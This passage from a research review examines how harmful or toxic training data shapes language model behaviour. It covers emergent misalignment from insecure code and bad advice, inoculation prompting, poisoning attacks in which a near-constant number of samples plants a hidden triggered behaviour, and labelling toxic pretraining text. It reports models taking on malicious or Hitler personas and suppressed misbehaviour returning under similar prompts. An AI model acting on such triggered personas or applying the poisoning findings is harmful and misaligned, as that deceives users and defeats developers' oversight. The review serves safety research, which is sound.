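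The effect also occurs with data other than code and in models other than OpenAI's. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open Chinese model, behaved similarly after training on a mixture that contained bad security advice. The cue was a request to explain things as if to a complete beginner, which many real users might make.

### Good examples afterwards

Dubiński and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o first on insecure code alone, then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations. With the coding cue, 0.41% of answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. That is only about 10 of 2,400 answers, from three training runs with 100 answers to each of eight questions.

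The result also shows that share can't be the whole explanation. The code dataset had 6,000 examples, so over both steps together the share of bad data was

6,000 / (6,000 + 10,000) = 37.5%

When the researchers shuffled good and bad data together at shares between 20% and 90%, the rate with the cue was mostly between 22% and 25%. When the good data came last, the rate was 0.41%. The two experiments weren't designed to match in length, but the difference is about fiftyfold, and order is the most obvious explanation. The 4chan models, unlike most emergently misaligned models, also received their corrective training last.

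Changing the training prompts left more misalignment in place. GPT-4.1 had seemed unharmed by training on the teaching control, in which users ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose. But when Dubiński and colleagues framed the test questions as material for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. For GPT-4o, the rate was only 0.3%.

Inoculation prompts are instructions added during training that request or excuse the bad behaviour, so that the behaviour is weaker evidence about the assistant's own character. In one test, GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Once the instruction was removed, the model passed the standard test, but it still gave misaligned answers under other system prompts, including one that merely told it to be a truth-seeking AI.

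In another dataset, the bad share was only 3%, with 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography and 3,000 ordinary ones. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when the prompt used the special format of those 90 examples. After training with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most models almost never gave that name. Putting that prompt back raised the rate to nearly 100%, and even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, brought back the Hitler persona in some models.

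Inoculation worked better when the training replies resembled what the model would have written itself. GPT-4.1's misalignment rate under the inoculation prompt was 21.6% after training on another model's deliberately false trivia answers and 11.6% after training on its own. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training replies included the reasoning behind each false answer, though part of that drop occurred even when the researchers left the reasoning text out.

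### When clean data don't dilute

Some bad data stays effective however much clean text surrounds it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that whether a model learns to behave badly in response to a hidden trigger depends mainly on the absolute number of bad examples, not their share of the data. This held in both pretraining and fine-tuning. Clean documents don't contain the trigger, so even after more of them are added, every example that does contain it still shows the bad behaviour.

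The same reasoning fits Baines and colleagues' shipping experiment, where changing 2% of the fine-tuning examples was enough to override the midtraining. Those examples were the only ones in the fine-tuning data that showed what to do when the charter and the price conflicted.

Adding clean data can make things worse. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) describe cases where bad examples had little effect alone but produced a hidden, triggered behaviour once the researchers added similar clean examples. They suggest that the contrast with clean examples helps the model connect the behaviour with whatever sets the bad examples apart. Their language models were small, and they did not test pretraining. Still, the finding undermines the rule that a lower share of bad data is always safer, and a developer who tests a batch of data in isolation may wrongly conclude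 it is harmless.

Toxic pretraining data might also help partly through its contrast with clean text. A corpus that is nine tenths clean gives the model many chances to compare abusive writing with ordinary writing on the same subjects. Clarke and colleagues mention the 4chan result as a related case in which the effect of some training data depends on the rest. Nobody has tested whether the benefit requires clean text that resembles the toxic text.

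Hu's results fit this explanation less well. Nearly all the medical answers in the mixtures were bad and nearly all the others were good, so the damage should have stayed mostly within medicine. But 1% bad data was enough to lower Qwen's score on honesty tests that weren't about medicine. Small models may be worse at separating contexts, or the tests may detect a general weakening that has little to do with malice.

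### Bad examples are not equally bad

A percentage also treats all bad examples as equal, and they aren't. Paulo and colleagues estimated how much each piece of bad advice contributed to misalignment. In the simpler version of their method, the score of an example is

influence = cos(g₁, g₂)

where g₁ is the direction in which training on that example pushes the model's weights, and g₂ is the direction that makes misaligned answers to the test questions more likely. A score near 1 means that the example pushes the model almost straight towards misalignment.

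They checked the estimates by retraining, with 12 runs for each version of the dataset. Removing a random 20% of the career advice barely changed the misalignment rate of 45%. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. When they trained only on a selected 5%, the rate ranged from about 20% to 60%, depending on which examples they kept.

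The highest-scoring examples are brazen. One tells a worker returning after a three-year break to say they were undercover for an intelligence agency, and adds that Seattle strictly prohibits networking events. One of the lowest-scoring examples recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years' experience who asked for advanced training. That is poor advice, but a careless adviser might give it in good faith. Examples that were clearly wrong and overconfident tended to score higher, consistent with Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' finding about implausible answers. But selecting examples by such properties changed the misalignment rate less than selecting them by influence, and Paulo and colleagues say they have no convincing account of what makes an example influential.

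The worst examples also differ from model to model. For car advice, the rankings from most pairs of models had correlations between 0.3 and 0.6, and for career and educational advice some correlations were negative. Rankings from two runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. A threshold such as 25% is therefore specific to the model and dataset. The 10% figure for 4chan may be too, since some posts surely teach a model more about toxicity than others, and Li and colleagues varied only the number of posts.

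Good examples also differ in how much they reduce misalignment. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) describes mixing general instruction data into harmful fine-tuning sets at shares from 1% to 50%. If misalignment comes from a bad persona that fits the training data well, the most useful additions should be replies that this persona would be unlikely to write. Dubiński and colleagues report that choosing examples this way was the most effective defence tested in *In-Training Defenses*. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that mixing in a model's statements about itself reduced misalignment more than mixing in ordinary instruction data. Combining these statements with an inoculation prompt also reduced conditional misalignment.

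The harm from bad data also depends on the size and number of training steps. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models learn to write insecure code before they become broadly misaligned, so stopping early can prevent much of the harm. For GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its usual value, with the same share of bad data, removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the coding task. Pretraining and fine-tuning also differ in the size and number of their training steps, and comparing only token counts and percentages of bad data leaves out these differences.

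### Pretraining shares at the end of training

The share of bad data explains quite a lot about the effects of fine-tuning. A model stays well behaved if the data also includes enough good examples of the same kind as the bad ones. If the good examples are of another kind, it still behaves well at least in ordinary conversation. This suggests that a model fine-tuned on data with as small a share of bad examples as the 4chan corpus would often pass the standard tests.

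But even with only 10% 4chan posts in its training data, a model produced much more toxic text before correction than the clean model did when both were prompted with sentences from ordinary web pages. That would be surprising if it had learned to be abusive only in forum threads. Some of those sentences may have looked like the start of a forum post, or the abuse may have spread beyond forum threads, as GPT-4.1's misalignment spread from fish recipes to ordinary questions. Either way, the low share doesn't explain why the model then became easier to correct.

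As of December 2026, no one seems to have run the opposite test either, which would fine-tune a finished assistant on billions of tokens, a tenth of them toxic or harmful. The mixtures described here have thousands of examples, and at that size a 1% share may leave too few bad ones for the model to learn from. A run of 22 billion tokens with 10% bad data would contain over a thousand times as much bad text as the usual fine-tuning set, but as a much smaller share of the data. It would show whether the amount of bad text matters in fine-tuning. Such a run need not be expensive for a small model, since Li and colleagues trained each of theirs from scratch in under 12 hours on 16 GPUs.

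## Labelling bad text as bad

Besides mixing in good examples, researchers can add context to the bad ones. They can mark a document as abusive, or add a request that explains why an assistant would write such a reply. If the harm depends on whose behaviour the text seems to show, this context should remove much of the harm while still letting the model learn from the content.

### Toxicity labels in pretraining

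In an early test at NVIDIA, *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) cut a large corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each with Perspective API. They counted samples that scored 0.5 or higher as toxic, which was about 4% of them. They put a sentence such as "This is a toxic post" in front of 90% of the toxic samples, and a matching "non-toxic" sentence in front of 90% of the samples that scored below 0.1. They pretrained models on this labelled corpus, on the unlabelled corpus, and on a version where non-toxic samples replaced the toxic ones. The training stage, the plain-document format and the number of samples stayed the same, so the experiment isolates labelling and removal fairly well.

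The table gives the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, with prompts from Gehman and colleagues.

| Parameters | No labels | Toxic samples replaced | Labels, ordinary prompt | Labels, prompt marked non-toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 357 million | 35% | 30% | 33% | 14% |
| 1.3 billion | 37% | 31% | 34% | 14% |
| 8.3 billion | 35% | 28% | 30% | 11% |

Marking the prompt as non-toxic reduced toxic output far more than removing toxic text from the corpus did. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that marking the prompt as toxic should be just as effective at increasing toxic output.

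On ordinary prompts, labelling helped less than removal. Toxic samples without a label made up 0.41% of the corpus, and all samples without a label made up 65.14%, so the toxic share of the unlabelled text was only

0.41 / 65.14 ≈ 0.6%

On ordinary prompts, labelling the toxic samples achieved about a third of the improvement from removing them in the smallest model, just over half in the middle one and about two thirds in the largest. Labelling should have worked nearly as well as removal if the models had treated unlabelled text as a separate context, so some of the abuse evidently carried over to prompts without the label. Larger models may separate the two kinds of text better, but three sizes are too few to be sure.

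Prabhumoye and colleagues did not try the non-toxic sentence on models trained without labels, so part of its effect could come from ordinary prompting. That part is probably small, because Li and colleagues found that asking their clean model to be respectful hardly changed its score on prompts from the same collection.

The results for recognizing offensive text fit the 4chan account less well. Replacing the toxic samples raised the 8.3-billion-parameter model's detection score from 54.7 to 61.0, where guessing gives 50, and labelling raised it to 61.7. So a model can get better at this task while reading less toxic text, at least when other text takes its place. Longpre and colleagues found the opposite with filters that shrank the corpus.

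### Rewritten passages, refusals and a warning token

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, went further and changed the harmful text itself. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and had a language model rewrite pages scoring 1 to 3 to add context that explained the harm. For example, a bare page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what the picture shows and why it happened. They turned pages scoring 4 or 5 into dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request, and then into short moral lessons. They also inserted copies of a special warning token at random positions in unsafe text, equal to 5% of its length.

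The researchers pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different combinations and gave them all the same instruction tuning, which included safety examples. Afterwards, every model refused nearly all harmful requests. They then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which tends to weaken safety training, and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils.

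| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten passages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, with the warning token | About 8% |

The model trained only on the safest text did worse than the one trained on everything. Maini and colleagues take this as a sign that a model has to see unsafe material to learn how to respond to it. Li and colleagues concluded something similar from 4chan data. But the test measures compliance with harmful requests, not rudeness or malice, and the five-point gap is not large.

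Most of the steps in the table do more than label bad text. Rewriting replaces the harmful text, and the refusals, some of which are written in the assistant voice, train the model in the behaviour that the test measures. Only the warning token leaves the original words in place and marks them. It also makes possible a decoding method, SafeBeam, which keeps several candidate continuations at each step and discards the half most likely to be followed by the warning token. The 8% figure probably depends on this method.

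When the researchers introduced the token only in fine-tuning, the rate was about 30%, and they conclude that models need to learn it in pretraining. Comparing 8% with 30% exaggerates the importance of the stage, because the second model had ordinary pretraining without the rewritten passages, refusals or lessons. Compared with matching models that lacked it, the token lowered the rate by about 12 points when introduced in pretraining (from 20.0% to 8%) and by about 9 points when introduced in fine-tuning (from 38.8% to 30%). The proportional reduction was still larger in pretraining, at about three fifths compared with about a quarter in fine-tuning.

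### When the measures start

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), members of the same group, then varied the timing in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, using only safe text until they added the rewritten passages, refusals and tagged text after 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of the run. The model in the 100% condition never trained on the added material. Starting later also reduced the amount of this material, so the experiment varies timing and amount together.

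With ordinary sampling, the safest base models were those that started on safety material 20% or 60% of the way through training, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. After instruction tuning, the models that started partway through again did best. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at 20% gave the strongest protection. These results suggest that the amount of safety material is not all that matters, because the model that had it from the beginning never did best.

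That model did perform best at all three stages when the researchers used SafeBeam. To find out why, they trained linear probes to tell safe from unsafe web text using the activations in each model's final layer. The earlier the measures started, the better the probes separated the two, and the effect was larger when the data included the warning token.

So the model with the clearest internal distinction was the safest only when the decoding method used that distinction. Similarly, the 4chan models wrote more abuse before correction and less afterwards. But against GCG, the automated attack that Li and colleagues also used, SafeBeam worked best on the models that started at 20% or 60%, even though their representations were less clearly separated.

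Safe-only training also seems to have reduced the model's factual knowledge. On TriviaQA, a test of general facts, the model trained with safety material from the start answered 12.7% of questions correctly, compared with 6.0% for the safe-only model. Their averages over seven tests were much closer, at 37.2% and 36.1%.

Sam and colleagues did not train a model first on safe text and then on the same harmful pages without rewriting or tags. Their results therefore can't show how much of the benefit came from labelling and how much came simply from exposure to harmful subjects.

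### Asking for the bad behaviour in fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, the label can be a request, as in inoculation prompting. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed this method at the same time, agreed on its name, and both titled their papers *Inoculation Prompting*. They add a request for the unwanted trait to each training prompt and leave the replies unchanged. They then fine-tune as usual and remove the request afterwards.

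The bad replies still appear in the assistant turn and make up the same share of the data. Only the reason for them changes, as in the teaching control, which Tan and colleagues regard as an early case of inoculation.

They first showed the effect with harmless traits. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on answers to mathematics problems written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. A model trained with the instruction "You always respond in Spanish" later wrote English in capitals in 75% of its answers when asked to be concise. A model trained with an instruction to use capitals wrote ordinary lower-case Spanish 96% of the time, although the fine-tuning data contained no examples of either combination.

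They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, on replies that exploit flaws in how harmless tasks are graded, and on odd aesthetic preferences such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from all three. The models still learned the narrow habits in their training data, so the one trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code. Whether keeping such a habit is useful or harmful depends on what the developer wanted from the data.

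An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, but a placebo of similar length and style that didn't mention them had no such effect. This is good evidence that the method doesn't work merely by making training prompts look different from test prompts.

### Why a request would protect the model

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad replies less surprising, so that training has less to change. Wichers and colleagues turn a similar idea into a rough formula:

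change on ordinary prompts = k × (T* − Tₛ)

Here T* is the level of the trait in the training replies, Tₛ is the level that the instruction produces before fine-tuning, and k is how well the change carries over to prompts without the instruction. Suppose the replies have an average rudeness of 0.36 and k is 1. If an instruction to be mean already brings the model's rudeness to 0.30, training should raise its rudeness on ordinary prompts by only 0.06. If the model is trained without an instruction and starts at 0.02, its rudeness should rise by 0.34.

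The formula predicts that instructions that bring out more of the trait before training will protect better. In four of five tests, the correlation between how much an instruction brought out the trait and how well it protected was between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, a base model learned to write code that passes a given test case and fails on others. None of the instructions made it cheat before training, yet inoculation still reduced the cheating afterwards. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that common inoculation prompts often fail to bring out bad advice or broader misalignment in an untrained model, perhaps because the model refuses. Telling it to play "a villainous and wicked advisor" brought out more.

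So surprise can't be the whole explanation. Fine-tuning may also tie the trait to the instruction, since the two always appear together. This would explain why Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models can still misbehave on prompts that resemble their training. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) adds that prompts tend to bring back more of the suppressed behaviour when their activations are closer to those of the inoculation context.

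The instruction also does not always work through its meaning. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that they had told to love owls. The fine-tuned model named the owl as its favourite animal in about 25% of answers, up from about 10%. An instruction to love owls prevented this rise, and so did an instruction to hate them, but an instruction to love birds did not. The word "owl" seems to have mattered more here than any character the instruction described.

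The method can also block traits that the model is meant to learn. In a small test by Wichers and colleagues, the training replies were meant to teach empathy but were also playful, and an instruction to be playful stopped the model from learning either trait. They explain that playful replies tend to be empathetic too, so the instruction already produced much of the empathy in the training replies. Wording also mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" protected a model against learning to flatter users, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective.

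### Teaching the meaning of a label first

If a label works through what the model already associates with it, researchers should be able to make a new label work by teaching the model those associations first. Tan and colleagues tried this by training a model to speak German as "Alice" and Spanish as "Bob". "You are Alice" then worked as an inoculation prompt for German replies, but it failed in a model without that earlier training.

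O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) did the same with harmful data and plain documents in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, Geodesic's experiment with a marked mode for misbehaviour. They marked the mode with a new token that had no prior meaning, and midtrained the 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of documents explaining the token, along with an equal amount of ordinary text. In one document, an assistant tells a user with jaw pain and a heavy left arm to take ibuprofen and wait. A researcher's note then explains that this was deliberate and that the assistant would normally send the user to emergency care.

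After ordinary chat training, they fine-tuned the model on 18,447 pieces of risky medical, financial and sports advice with the mark in the system prompt, then tested it without the mark. They fine-tuned the comparison model with the same prompts but had not trained it on the documents.

| Test | Comparison model | Model that had read the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Risky advice on new questions | 49% | 21% |
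| Average of six broader tests | 41% | 17% |

Both models were fine-tuned on the same harmful replies, in the same proportion and at the same place in the assistant turn. Their results differed because the mark meant different things to them, so plain documents can change what later harmful fine-tuning teaches. In the earlier Geodesic experiment, no kind of pretraining text consistently protected a model from bad advice, but that experiment had no such link between the documents and the fine-tuning prompts.

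Documents about rogue AIs or misuse also helped, though they did not focus on risky advice. The model kept harmless features of the training replies, such as writing in German or in Shakespearean prose. But the protection was incomplete, and prompts similar to those used in fine-tuning weakened it further. The results did not hold reliably in models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. An ordinary inoculation prompt did better on risky advice and about as well on the broader tests, so for now the result is more useful as evidence about labels than as a defence.

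### Abusive Reddit replies in the assistant turn

Wichers and colleagues also ran the experiment closest to fine-tuning on 4chan posts. They chose 24,000 post-and-reply pairs from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and others argue against it, keeping replies that were both persuasive and toxic. These replies averaged 0.36 on a harassment scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then trained the base model Qwen2-7B to write the replies in the assistant turn.

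They tried five inoculation instructions and averaged the results over five training runs. Their baseline was a model trained without any instruction and asked to be nice only during testing. Four of the five instructions led to less harassment than this baseline. The strongest wording, which asked for a "very mean and disrespectful" response, worked better than milder ones. Asking for a response that would trigger a moderation system did not work, perhaps because the model couldn't connect that description with insults. Unrelated instructions such as "Answer in English" did worse than the four that worked.

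The inoculated models were slightly more persuasive, so they still learned the useful part of the data, though the judge may have preferred politer arguments. Preliminary experiments suggest the protection may weaken with longer training. Using the instructions with civil Reddit replies, which contained nothing to guard against, made the model worse at following instructions in general.

### One abusive post in four forms

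The forum post discussed earlier calls the drivers of a certain car brain-dead clowns. A developer could train on it in four ways.

Abusive text used as a bare document in pretraining should have the same effect as the 4chan posts, making the model more abusive at first but, at a moderate share of the data, easier to correct. The experiments with tweets suggest that fine-tuning a finished assistant on such documents would cause general damage more than malice, but no careful test has used abusive posts in this form.

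Putting "This is a toxic post" in front of a toxic document during pretraining should make the document do a little less harm on ordinary prompts, and prompting with the opposite label should then strongly reduce toxic output. Labelling could plausibly also help later detoxification, because Sam and colleagues' probes found labelled text easier to tell apart from safe text. Nobody seems to have tested this by pretraining on the same posts with and without labels and then applying the same steering or DPO to both models.

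Now suppose a user asks what the assistant thinks of the car, and the post is the reply. Training on many such replies should make the assistant ruder to everyone. It might also make it somewhat malicious, since training on even friendly answers full of swearing had a small effect of this kind, and this reply is hostile. Wichers and colleagues measured harassment and compliance with harmful requests but did not ask the open questions used to detect emergent misalignment.

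If the user instead asks for a mean and disrespectful opinion of the car, the same reply is an example of following instructions. An assistant trained on this version should stay more polite by default, though a prompt resembling the request could still trigger insults. It isn't clear how readily the assistant would insult people on request. The inoculated Reddit model was less abusive than the ordinary one even when asked to be mean, but two of the six models Wichers and colleagues tested became more willing to misbehave on request. No published experiment has compared all four forms using the same posts and the same starting model.
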